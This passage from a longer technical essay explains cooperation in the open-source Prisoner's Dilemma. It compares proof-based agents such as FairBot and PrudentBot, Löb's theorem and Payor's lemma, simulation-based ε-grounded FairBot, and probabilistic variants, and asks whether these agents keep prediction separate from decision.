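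With a limit on proof length, FairBot(*k*)'s search against DefectBot is finite, so PA *can* prove, by going through every text of up to *k* characters, that the search fails. That proof is enormously longer than *k*, so it matters how much effort PrudentBot puts into each check. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, observes that these details matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot and leave open problems. Barasz and colleagues had said that versions with limits could be constructed for all the programs in their paper. Critch and colleagues are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to do this for every modal agent.

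### When the proof systems differ

If such a small change of theory can decide whether PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy, the handshake may be more fragile than it looked. The forum post *Comparing Payor & Löb*, apparently written by Abram Demski in November 2025, makes this criticism of cooperation based on Löb's theorem in general. An agent that is confident in two proof systems should not care much which one it uses, but in these handshakes the choice can decide whether the agents cooperate. The post connects the problem with uncertainty. Löb's theorem has no obvious counterpart for an agent that has probabilistic beliefs instead of proving things, and the post considers a related result, Payor's lemma, more promising.

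For FairBots alone, the complaint is too strong. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can use different proof systems and still cooperate. It is enough that there is some common system S, to which Löb's theorem applies, such that both programs' systems prove everything S proves, and S can prove this about them. Their example is extreme: one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is *in*consistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, and the handshake needs only PA. (The FairBot with the false axiom would be easy to exploit, though. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent would in fact defect, and this FairBot would "prove" that it cooperates.)

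PrudentBot is a better case for the complaint. Suppose it meets a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore can't prove that the FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it defects. The FairBot finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too. Each gets 1, although both programs have good rules and sound proof systems. If the FairBot had used PA, each would have gotten 2.

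The problem arises because the FairBot uses a stronger proof system than PrudentBot allows for. Filan made the same point on AXRP, saying that a program that uses too strong a proof system makes it harder for others to prove things about it. Barasz and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is for PrudentBot to use a much stronger theory, PA+*n* for some large *n*, in the check against DefectBot. This lets it recognise more potential cooperators without becoming less safe, because the other check still protects it. With PA+2 it would cooperate with the FairBot in the example, but someone could then write a FairBot that uses PA+2, and the same problem would recur.

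*Comparing Payor & Löb* directs its complaint particularly at a more ambitious kind of agent, which looks for the best consequence it can prove for each available action and then takes the action whose provable consequence is best. Because this agent compares everything it can prove, the proof system has many more chances to affect the result than it does with FairBot, which has to prove only one fixed sentence.

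### Running the opponent after all

A program can also avoid proofs and simply run its opponent's code. Two programs that do this run each other forever, but a small change prevents it. The *ε-grounded FairBot*, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, follows this rule:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

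Suppose A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.1. A usually runs B, which usually runs A, and so on. Each run has one chance in ten of ending the chain by cooperating outright, so the average chain has 1/ε = 10 runs, including the first. About one chain in 200 has more than 50 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the action of the program it ran, so A cooperates. The same holds for B, so both players always get 2.

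In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld compared this to tit for tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

Now suppose B submits DefectBot instead. With probability ε, A's program cooperates and B gets 3. Otherwise A's program runs DefectBot, copies its defection, and B gets 1. On average B gets

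3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

With ε = 0.1 that is 1.2, well below the 2 that B would get by cooperating. Always defecting does not pay as long as 1 + 2ε is at most 2, which means that ε is at most 1/2. (Oesterheld's own limit is 2/3, because his payoffs are different.)

B can't do better by mixing its actions either. If it cooperates with probability *q*, it gets 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε) on average, which rises with *q* when ε is below 1/2. B also can't cooperate when A's program runs it and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input both times.

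The ε-grounded FairBot is simpler but slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it gets 0 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 0.9, where FairBot gets 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

### A prover meets a simulator

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld considers what happens when the two players use different methods. If one player submits FairBot and the other submits the ε-grounded FairBot, the programs still cooperate. Let *a* be "FairBot cooperates" and *b* be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, whatever its random choice".

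1. □*b* → *a*, by FairBot's rule.
2. *a* → *b*. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, it does too.
3. □*b* → *b*, from lines 1 and 2.
4. *b*, by Löb's theorem.
5. *a*, because FairBot finds the proof of *b*.

The proof in PA is about a random program, but it needs very little probability theory. Oesterheld treats the randomness as an endless string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program can cooperate outright when the first three bits are all 0, and the proof only has to cover the case where they are and the case where they aren't.

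PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it can't be proved to always defect. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot check whether PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, θ can be at most 0.9. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9 on average, the same as against DefectBot.

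The note covers four programs: FairBot, the adjusted PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. With suitable values of ε and θ, any two of them cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program. This is good evidence that this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on both programmers having the same idea. It doesn't answer the complaint about proof systems, since Oesterheld has every prover use the same PA and PA+1. CliqueBot still cooperates only with its copies.

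### What each method can't do

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what an opponent like a large neural network will do, though running it may still be easy. In 2026 Oesterheld, who likes the proof-based work, also questioned which real programs one can prove things about. Filan replied that he treats the proofs as a model of agents who have good beliefs about each other. He hoped that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, but didn't know whether it does.

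It is less clear whether simulation or proof is faster. Filan thought long chains of simulation were wasteful because the programs go back and forth about 1/ε times to reach an answer that a proof of fixed length could give. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect what the chain will do and skip it. Critch and colleagues also argue that proof can be more efficient if programs search first for the claims most likely to end the loop early.

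These comparisons assume a good way to find the proof. Critch and colleagues write FairBot(*k*) to go through texts in alphabetical order, and with only 26 letters there are more than 10¹⁴¹ texts of 100 characters. They expect real programs to use better search methods.

Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε, and ε = 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 new runs. The expected number of runs reaches about 357 in the tenth generation and keeps growing. Simulating only one opponent, picked at random, stops the growth, but the program may miss information it needs.

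In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and nobody else anything. Player 1 can leave the payoffs alone, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves the payoffs alone, each player gets 6. If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11. Pushing it below 6 requires both that player 1 take 3 from it and that player 3 defect as well, which leaves it with 5. But if player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for a defection in a simulation further down, so it can't tell which of them to punish.

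Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program acts without simulating anyone if the next number is below ε. Otherwise it removes that number and runs all the programs on the rest of the sequence. Every branch stops at the same number, so the simulations end and give the program everyone's actions at each earlier step. Such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to by acting against it, but they can't reach all of these outcomes without a shared sequence. Oesterheld admitted in the interview that this has a drawback, because the players have to agree on a source of randomness and on how to use it.

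He also discussed the old problem of CooperateBot, with which the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. PrudentBot's remedy, which checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, struck him as "hacky". A better test is whether the opponent would still cooperate *if the program itself defected*. But the program may never defect, and it is hard to say what "if it defected" means when its code already fixes its action.

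Oesterheld wasn't sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. A player might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who defects against CooperateBot to gain the extra unit, as PrudentBot does, then loses the other program's cooperation. Whether that matters depends on who is likely to have written the opponent. In a tournament full of careless entries, Oesterheld would try to exploit the CooperateBots, but if he knew that an expert had submitted one, he would suspect that "something funny is going on".

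## Payor's lemma: cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a question that resembles "what would the opponent do if this program defected?" but has an exact meaning. His program checks whether the opponent would cooperate if there were a *proof* that the program itself cooperates. This condition uses □*a* rather than *a*, and PA can express it whatever the program goes on to do.

Two programs that act on the answer will cooperate, and the proof needs neither Löb's theorem nor the self-referring sentence *s* at the centre of Löb's argument. It uses Payor's lemma, which Critch (2023) published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* and credited to Payor.

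### The lemma in six lines

Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □*x* → *x*, then PA proves *x*. Payor's lemma has the same conclusion, but its hypothesis is that PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The following lines are all theorems of PA, given this hypothesis.

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, then it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
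3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the supposition.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), by necessitation from line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch estimates that a proof of cooperation takes about 18 lines if it starts by proving Löb's theorem and about 6 with Payor's lemma, though the exact ratio depends on how many small steps share a line. The shorter proof also doesn't need internal necessitation (□*y* → □□*y*) or the construction of a self-referring sentence, both of which the proof of Löb's theorem uses. The self-reference is already in *x*, because the sentences that satisfy the supposition usually describe programs whose rules mention their own behaviour.

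Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch reads □*x* → *x* as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if there is a proof that the group will cooperate, then it does. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. A proof that the group cooperates would also prove that it is trustworthy, so by this assumption the group would cooperate. This shows that the group is trustworthy, and because we have now proved that, the group cooperates.

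"Trustworthy" here means only that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it does. A group of defectors therefore also counts as trustworthy if there is no such proof.

### Critch's group theorem

Critch used the lemma to show how a whole group can cooperate. Suppose the group has three members, A, B and C. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the statements "A cooperates", "B cooperates" and "C cooperates", and let *e* be "*a* and *b* and *c*", meaning that everyone cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove □*e* → *e*, that is, if it can prove that everyone would cooperate if there were a proof that everyone cooperates.

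1. □(□*e* → *e*) → *a*, and likewise for *b* and *c*. These are the members' rules.
2. □(□*e* → *e*) → *e*, from line 1.
3. *e*, by Payor's lemma.

The members can use different proof systems, as long as each system contains PA. Critch then reads □*y* as "all three systems prove *y*". The lemma requires only that □ obey necessitation and distribution. This □ obeys necessitation because all three systems prove anything PA proves, and it obeys distribution because any system that proves both *y* and *y* → *z* also proves *z*.

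Under the members' rule, a member would also cooperate if it proved that there is *no* proof of *e*, because in logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. That is the worst time to cooperate. One reader of Critch's post thought this made the agents self-destructive and wondered why anyone would build them that way.

A member can't find such a proof, because if PA is consistent, it can't prove any sentence to be unprovable. For example, suppose C is DefectBot. Then *e* is false, and A could establish □*e* → *e* only by proving that *e* is unprovable. A's search therefore fails, and A defects. The proof of cooperation avoids Löb's theorem, but the group's safety still depends on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

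### Payor's own constructions

Payor's simplest construction has two programs with different rules:

- A cooperates if it proves □*a* → *b*.
- B cooperates if it proves *a*.

B's rule is the half of FairBot's rule that produces cooperation. A's rule is new, and it makes the proof almost trivial:

1. □*a* → *b*, by B's rule.
2. □(□*a* → *b*), by necessitation.
3. *a*, by A's rule.
4. □*a*, by necessitation.
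5. *b*, from lines 1 and 4.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), someone who is apparently Payor explains how he arrived at this. When A works out what B will do, it finds that B is checking whether A cooperates, and following that check leads back to A in a loop. It bothered him that A didn't take a shortcut, since the thing B is checking is "directly under our control". A can instead suppose that B's check succeeds and see what B does next.

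Payor also considered having A look for a proof of *a* → *b* (if A cooperates, B cooperates) instead of □*a* → *b*. This works if A cooperates *only* when it finds the proof, because B can then always verify A's cooperation. But if A might also cooperate for some other reason, B might fail to verify this and defect, which would make *a* → *b* false. The condition □*a* → *b* avoids the problem because B responds to a proof of A's cooperation, not to the cooperation itself.

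With three members, each can check that if there were a proof of its own cooperation, the other two would cooperate. This also works, but the proof is harder to follow because it treats the members one at a time. Payor thought it cleaner to give the group a shared mechanism, M. Let *m* be the sentence "M activates".

- A, B and C each cooperate if they prove *m*.
- M activates if and only if it proves □*m* → (*a* and *b* and *c*).

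The members' rules already guarantee that □*m* → (*a* and *b* and *c*), so M finds its proof and activates. The members can verify that it does, so they all cooperate. In a human group, M might be a trusted leader or an agreed procedure. Payor doesn't always prefer this arrangement, because putting the choice in one place makes the group easier to manipulate when people don't check M properly.

He had hoped that these constructions would do more than Löb's theorem could. After writing them down, he noticed that a similar mechanism could *prove* Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □*a* → *a*, and let M activate if and only if it proves *m* → *a*.

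1. *m* → □*m*. M activates only if a certain proof exists, so internal necessitation makes its activation provable.
2. *m* → □*a*. If M activates, there is a proof of *m* → *a*, and by line 1 there is also a proof of *m*.
3. *m* → *a*, from line 2 and the supposition.
4. *m*, because line 3 is what M was looking for.
5. *a*, from lines 3 and 4.

If we write *s* for "*m* → *a*", then *m* is the same as □*s*, and *s* amounts to □*s* → *a*, which is exactly the sentence in Löb's own proof. Payor concluded that his constructions might be more like Löb's theorem than he had thought, and said he was now confused. He later added that he thought they had better foundations, because of results about probability, but that he couldn't yet explain why.

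### Two worlds deep

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, posted by transhumanist_atom_understander, gives a different reason for preferring Payor's approach. The writer wanted to picture a player working through the game, as in "if I do this, he'll do that", and could never do so with Löb's theorem.

The post uses possible worlds, a standard tool of modal logic. Each sentence is true or false at each world, and some worlds are *visible* from others. The sentence □*x* is true at a world if *x* is true at every world visible from it. To prove that a program cooperates, we suppose that it defects at some starting world and look for a contradiction.

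Let both programs follow Payor's rule, so that *a* ↔ □(□*a* → *b*) and *b* ↔ □(□*b* → *a*). Suppose that A defects at the starting world.

1. Then □(□*a* → *b*) is false there, so there is a visible world V where □*a* is true and *b* is false.
2. B defects at V, so by the same reasoning there is a world U, visible from V, where □*b* is true and *a* is false.
3. But □*a* is true at V, so *a* has to be true at every world visible from V, including U. This is a contradiction, so A cooperates.

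V is A's picture of B, assuming there is a proof that A cooperates. U is B's picture of A within V. The author summarizes this as "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done," meaning that the nesting stops there.

With ordinary FairBots, the chain doesn't reach a contradiction in this way. A defects at the starting world because B defects at some visible world, B defects there because A defects at a further one, and so on. The author had found a contradiction only by using Löb's self-referring sentence, and that argument needed four worlds instead of two.

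The difference in depth depends on the method of proof. In GL, a chain of visible worlds can't go on forever, so anyone willing to use that fact can rule out the FairBots' endless chain immediately. The level-by-level calculation relies on the same fact. Level 0 corresponds to a world from which no other world is visible, so every □ sentence is true there. The author knows the rule but would rather not settle a match by saying that the alternative would go on forever, because nobody can imagine that discussion step by step. The count of worlds is therefore good evidence that people will find Payor's version easier to follow, but it doesn't show that the programs behave differently.

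*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) puts the same proof in everyday language. B *betrays* A if B defects even though there is a proof that A cooperates. A program with Payor's rule cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. A proof that the opponent cooperates also rules out betrayal, so the program cooperates whenever such a proof exists, and therefore never betrays anyone. If A can prove that B follows the rule too, it can prove that B won't betray it, so it cooperates.

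### The original FairBot in a new form

A follow-up to the possible-worlds post, published on 18 July 2026, is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, and the title's claim is correct. Suppose A follows Payor's rule, *a* ↔ □(□*a* → *b*), against any opponent B.

1. *a* → □*a*. If A cooperates, it has found a proof, and PA can verify that the proof exists and that A therefore cooperates.
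2. *a* → □□*a*, by internal necessitation from line 1.
3. *a* → (□□*a* → □*b*), by distributing the □ in A's rule.
4. *a* → □*b*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □*b* → *a*, because a proof of *b* easily becomes a proof of □*a* → *b*.
6. *a* ↔ □*b*, from lines 4 and 5.

Line 6 is the definition of FairBot. Payor's program therefore has all of FairBot's strengths and weaknesses, including its needless cooperation with CooperateBot.

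The six lines don't use Löb's theorem. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* says that proving the two definitions equivalent requires it, which is consistent because the theorem is needed for the other direction, showing that FairBot, whose rule is *a* ↔ □*b*, also satisfies Payor's rule. The difficult part is deriving *a* from □(□*a* → *b*). By internal necessitation, □*b* gives □□*b*, which for FairBot is equivalent to □*a*. So □(□*a* → *b*) gives □(□*b* → *b*). Löb's theorem then gives □*b*, and therefore *a*.

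This explains why Payor's proof is so short. His program cooperates if it finds a proof of □*a* → *b*. By Löb's theorem, such a proof is no easier to find than a proof of *b*, although it looks easier. FairBot follows the more cautious rule of cooperating only if it finds a proof of *b*, so Löb's theorem has to supply the remaining step in the proof that it cooperates. In Payor's program, the programmer has already written that step into the rule.

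*Is there only one FairBot* proves the same equivalence differently. It substitutes □*b* for *a* in Payor's rule and checks that GL proves the result. Since a definition of this kind has only one solution, that solution must be □*b*. Vladimir Slepnev's definition of FairBot looks different from both but is also equivalent. Based on these equivalences, the post raises the possibility that any modal agent is FairBot if it considers only how the opponent treats it, is unexploitable, and cooperates with itself.

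Payor's rule turns out to be FairBot, but not every rule that seems fair does. A commenter gave a counterexample, a program that cooperates if and only if □□*b*. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable if PA is sound, because then □□*b* implies □*b*, which implies *b*. But PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot, defects against this program. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The new program cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥, so PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't. Both programs therefore defect and get 1.

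The author of the possible-worlds post also tried to build a PrudentBot that doesn't test its opponent on DefectBot. This program would cooperate if and only if PA proves both of these:

- □*a* → *b*: the opponent cooperates if there is a proof that this program cooperates.
- □(not-*a*) → not-*b*: the opponent defects if there is a proof that this program defects.

This test seems to give an exact meaning to "if this program defected", but the program defects against everyone. The author later realised that it would fail to cooperate with FairBot and called the problem fatal. If □*a* and □(not-*a*) were both true, the opponent would have to cooperate and defect at once. So a program that had proved both conditions could also prove that □*a* and □(not-*a*) are not both true. Both would be true if PA were inconsistent, so this would be a proof in PA that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent,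 it has no such proof, so no opponent can pass the test. The author gave up writing such rules directly and suggested splitting the agent into a part that reports consequences and a part that acts on the reports.

### When proofs have a limit

The equivalence with FairBot assumes that proofs can be of any length. If their length is limited, Payor's rule can behave differently. Critch sketched a version of the lemma in which the program looks for a *long* proof that if *x* has a *short* proof, then *x* is true. The lengths differ because line 2 of the lemma turns a proof of *x* into a slightly longer proof of □*x* → *x*. He had not yet worked out the exact lengths.

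If the two length limits differ too much, A can end up cooperating with DefectBot. Say B is DefectBot, and A looks for a proof of up to a trillion characters that if *a* has a proof of up to 5 characters, then *b*. A can check every text of up to 5 characters and prove that none of them is a proof of *a*. The "if" part is then false, so the whole sentence is true, and A cooperates and gets 0. These figures are only illustrative, but the same thing happens whenever the long limit leaves enough room to check every short text.

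One reader of Critch's post proposed a program that looks for longer and longer proofs, and at each stage supposes a proof of its own cooperation that is slightly longer than the proof it is looking for. This would stop A from cooperating just because it had ruled out the supposed proof. If A proved that no such proof exists, it would cooperate, and a record of this would itself prove that A cooperates. If the extra length is enough for that record, the record would be a proof of the kind A had ruled out, so this can't happen in a sound theory.

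### Confidence in place of proof

According to LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, much of the interest in the lemma comes from the possibility that it also works for uncertain beliefs, where Löb's theorem does not.

Löb's theorem fails if □*x* means "the agent's credence in *x* is above 0.85", where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent knows that its credence in a coin landing heads is 0.5. It can then prove that it is not confident of heads, so it can also prove "if I am confident of heads, the coin will land heads", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for credences, the agent could then prove that the coin will land heads, which is absurd.

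Löb's proof depends on distribution, which credences don't obey. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.8 to *x* and *y* both being true, 0.1 to *x* being true and *y* false, and 0.1 to both being false. Its credence in *x* is then 0.9. Its credence in *x* → *y* is also 0.9, since this sentence is false only when *x* is true and *y* is false. But its credence in *y* is only 0.8, so it is confident of *x* and of *x* → *y*, but not of *y*.

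Payor's proof can manage with less. Distribution comes in only at line 2, where the sentence it applies to, *x* → (□*x* → *x*), is a theorem and not just something the agent believes. Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, pointed out that a weaker rule is enough here: if the theory *proves* *x* → *y*, then □*x* → □*y*. His version of the lemma lets the threshold be any fixed number between 0 and 1 and makes two assumptions about credences:

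- If the theory proves *x*, it also proves that the credence in *x* is 1.
- If the theory proves *x* → *y*, it also proves that the credence in *y* is at least as high as the credence in *x*.

The first assumption gives necessitation, because 1 is above any such threshold. The second gives the weaker form of distribution, because if the credence in *x* is above the threshold, the credence in *y* must be too. The six lines of the proof are then valid as before.

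Demski opened the post by asking readers to check his mathematics. An agent could satisfy both assumptions by giving credence 1 to everything, including contradictions. To rule that out, he would add that contradictions have credence 0, and probably also the usual rule for the probability of "*x* or *y*". He didn't know whether the whole set would be consistent. Sentences in the theory must be able to refer to its own credences, which allows sentences like "my credence in this sentence is below one half" that resemble the liar paradox. Demski conjectured that some form of the lemma would hold in many theories of this kind, but he regarded his own proof as very limited evidence for that.

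In November 2023 the LessWrong user yudhister claimed to have found a suitable theory in Paul Christiano's earlier work on agents that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. The post also gave a group version, in which each member cooperates if its credence that the group is trustworthy exceeds its own threshold. The thresholds can differ, because a credence that exceeds the highest threshold exceeds all of them.

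There seems to be a gap in the argument. In Christiano's theory, an agent whose credence is strictly above or below some number is certain of that fact, but it may not be certain when its credence exactly equals the number. The proof of the weaker distribution rule doesn't deal separately with a credence exactly at the threshold, where self-referring sentences are likely to cause trouble. In a later note, the author called the post's framing "somewhat confused" and said readers should not take it literally, but stood by some of the intuitions and didn't specify which part was wrong.

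Even if someone repairs the lemma, it would show only that agents of this kind cooperate with one another. They would also need to be safe against defectors, and the proof that Payor's rule is unexploitable doesn't carry over. That proof uses *a* → □*b*, whose derivation requires both internal necessitation and full distribution.

Suppose A knows that B is DefectBot, and cooperates if and only if it is confident that □*a* → *b*. If A is sure that it isn't confident of its own cooperation, then □*a* is false as far as A can tell, so A is confident that □*a* → *b* and cooperates. But if A can foresee this, it will become confident that it cooperates. Then □*a* → *b* looks false to A, because DefectBot defects anyway, so A defects. As long as A knows its own credences exactly, it can't settle on either answer. When A uses proofs instead of credences, Gödel's theorem prevents this.

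In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski notes that Payor's condition and Löb's are equivalent only because of Löb's theorem, so they should stop being equivalent once credences replace proofs. This would allow a program that is distinct from FairBot. He tried to turn Payor's lemma into a general method for choosing actions under uncertainty, but said he wasn't yet sure how.

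## Does the handshake keep prediction apart from decision?

Benson-Tilsen remarks that the handshake doesn't seem to keep predictions and decisions apart. Now that the programs are defined exactly, we can test this by asking whether FairBot's code has separate parts for predicting and deciding, whether the prediction would still be true if A had a different decision rule, and whether A can reach the prediction without taking its own rule into account. None of the papers or posts applies these three tests to FairBot, so the analysis below is new and based on the definitions, except where it credits others.

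### Two parts in the code

Barasz and colleagues write FairBot as an if–then–else instruction. The "if" part searches for a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates, and the rest returns "cooperate" if the search succeeds and "defect" if it fails. A programmer could change either part without changing the other, for example by using a faster search or swapping the two actions.

A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot* makes the division even plainer by writing the agents as short programs that all call the same function, `prove`. This function only has to finish every time and never return "true" for a false claim. It doesn't have to be good at finding proofs. A `prove` that always returned "false" would qualify, though FairBot would then defect against everyone. The function doesn't depend on what the calling program will do with the answer.

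In this notation FairBot has almost no separate deciding part. The whole program is one call to `prove` and returns the answer unchanged, so the only part of the decision left is the convention that "true" means "cooperate". That convention matters, since adding a single "not" produces a very different player.

The prediction and the decision also concern different sentences, at least when the players are different programs. A's prediction is *b*, "B cooperates with A", and its decision makes *a* true or false. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, *a* and *b* are the same sentence, so its decision makes the sentence it predicts true or false. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proves cooperation for this case using a single sentence *P*, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". It gets □*P* → *P* directly from FairBot's code, because a proof of *P* would satisfy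 the program's condition for cooperating.

Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two players are the same, and prefer a proof for two separate implementations. That proof keeps *a* and *b* distinct, but it still uses Löb's theorem to derive them together, as the single conclusion "*a* and *b*". A can therefore predict its own action by the same argument that predicts B's, and could reach both conclusions before its rule has produced any action.

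FairBot can also decide without predicting anything. When its search for a proof fails, it defects without having proved that B will defect. It does this even against the default cooperator, which in fact cooperates. So only FairBot's cooperation depends on a prediction.

FairBot still separates prediction from decision in the sense that one component works out facts and another turns them into actions.

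### Changing A's rule

A weather forecast doesn't change when someone decides to leave the umbrella at home. We can test whether FairBot's prediction is also independent of its decision by changing what A does with its prediction and checking whether B still acts the same way.

Let B remain FairBot, so *b* ↔ □*a*. Let A cooperate *unless* it proves that B cooperates, so *a* ↔ not □*b*. This is FairBot's code with the two actions swapped. It is a bad program to submit, since it cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, but it uses exactly the same proof search. The level-by-level calculation gives:

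| Level | □*b* | *a* | □*a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | false | false |

A cooperates and B defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 3. PA proved *b* under FairBot's own rule, but under the new rule *b* is false and PA does not prove it, even though B's code is unchanged.

In a comment on the possible-worlds post, Payor compares the table's levels to days, with each □ referring back in time and everything counting as true at the beginning. He credits the name "discursive time" to Sam Eisenstat. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* adds that if □ covers *every* earlier day, FairBot cooperates until its opponent defects once, and then defects for ever.

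On day 0, A assumes B will cooperate and defects. On day 1, A has seen B only cooperate, so it defects again, but B has now seen A defect and stops cooperating. From day 2 onwards, A can no longer assume B will cooperate, so A cooperates, but B never cooperates again.

In this picture, prediction and decision alternate. Each day's predictions depend only on earlier days, and that day's actions follow from those predictions. This resembles the switching back and forth that Salamon noticed in her own planning. But the days are stages in our calculation, and FairBot doesn't go through them. It searches for a complete proof, and whether that proof exists depends on how the whole sequence turns out.

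Suppose A's programmer changes A to defect once it has proved that B will cooperate, hoping to get 3 instead of 2. A already defects when it finds no proof, so it now defects in every case. PA can prove this from A's code, so B finds no proof that A cooperates and defects as well, and A gets 1. The proof that B will cooperate existed only as long as A's rule was to cooperate on finding it.

Any opponent that reads or runs A's code can make A's prediction depend on A's rule, even without Löb's theorem. CliqueBot, which Critch calls IsMeBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), only compares two texts, yet any prediction about it still has to change when A's code does. An opponent that runs A's program, such as the ε-grounded FairBot, creates the same dependence because it usually copies what that program does.

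### Predicting B without A's own rule

A's prediction of B can depend on A's decision rule without A having to reason about that rule. For example, if B cooperates only with programs shorter than a thousand characters, A can predict what B will do by counting its own characters. The handshake connects prediction and decision more closely, because A's decision rule is a premise in the proof.

The proof of mutual cooperation used □*b* → *a*, which comes from A's code, and □*a* → *b*, which comes from B's. Suppose A tries to predict B from B's code alone. It then has *b* ↔ □*a* but no information about *a*. This does not imply *b*, because B's code would be the same if A were DefectBot, and *b* is false in that match. A can conclude only that B will cooperate if there is a proof that A cooperates.

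When the opponent is CooperateBot, however, PA proves *b* directly from the opponent's code, and would do so whatever rule A followed. FairBot's prediction in that match is therefore independent of its decision. Whether FairBot keeps prediction and decision apart depends on its opponent, even though its search and rule stay the same.

There are cases in between:

| B | B cooperates if and only if | What A has to know about itself to predict B |
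|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (it always cooperates) | nothing |
| CliqueBot | A's text is identical to B's | its own text |
| TrollBot | PA proves that A cooperates with DefectBot | how it treats DefectBot |
| FairBot | PA proves that A cooperates with B | how it treats B |

A can predict CliqueBot by comparing two texts, without working out its own action. To predict TrollBot, A has to work out its own behaviour, but in a different match, so TrollBot's action would stay the same if A's programmer changed only how A treats TrollBot. FairBot is the only opponent in the table that A can't predict without considering the action it is about to take.

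Payor's form of FairBot seems to escape this. It cooperates if and only if it proves □*a* → *b*, meaning that B cooperates if there is a proof that A does. When B is FairBot, this sentence is half of B's rule. PA proves it without using anything about A, and it remains true if A's programmer swaps A's actions or submits DefectBot. So the prediction that Payor's program tries to prove doesn't depend on A's rule in either of the ways that *b* does.

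Yet Payor's program and FairBot are provably equivalent and take the same action against every opponent, even though only one of the predictions they act on depends on the program's own rule. So the answer for this test depends on which sentence the program looks for, and nobody could discover that by watching it play.

One might object that □*a* → *b* still mentions A's own cooperation. A version of this objection came up under *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, which describes Payor's rule in terms of betrayal, where B betrays A by defecting despite a proof that A cooperates. Payor suggested thinking of this as a sequence in which B first chooses whether to betray and A then responds. The post's author found it odd to treat betrayal as entirely B's choice, since it also requires a proof that A cooperates. A therefore decides whether B has the opportunity to betray.

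That is correct, but prediction and decision remain separate, because A's cooperation appears in □*a* → *b* only as a supposition. People use such suppositions when they plan. For example, someone can know that they would miss the last train if they stayed for another drink, without knowing whether they will stay.

A more serious limitation is that this "if" is weaker than the one people normally use in planning. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* warns that it doesn't express real dependence. When B is CooperateBot, □*a* → *b* is true simply because *b* is true, whatever A does. A can infer from the sentence that cooperating is safe, but not whether it makes any difference.

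### A proof that makes itself true

When FairBot does rely on its own rule to predict B, it is hard to say at what point it makes a choice. Two programs that would bring about *x* on finding a proof of *x* will do so whether *x* is good or bad, as the FairBots and the default cooperators showed. In a footnote, Barasz and colleagues say that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Someone had to choose this criterion, under which FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

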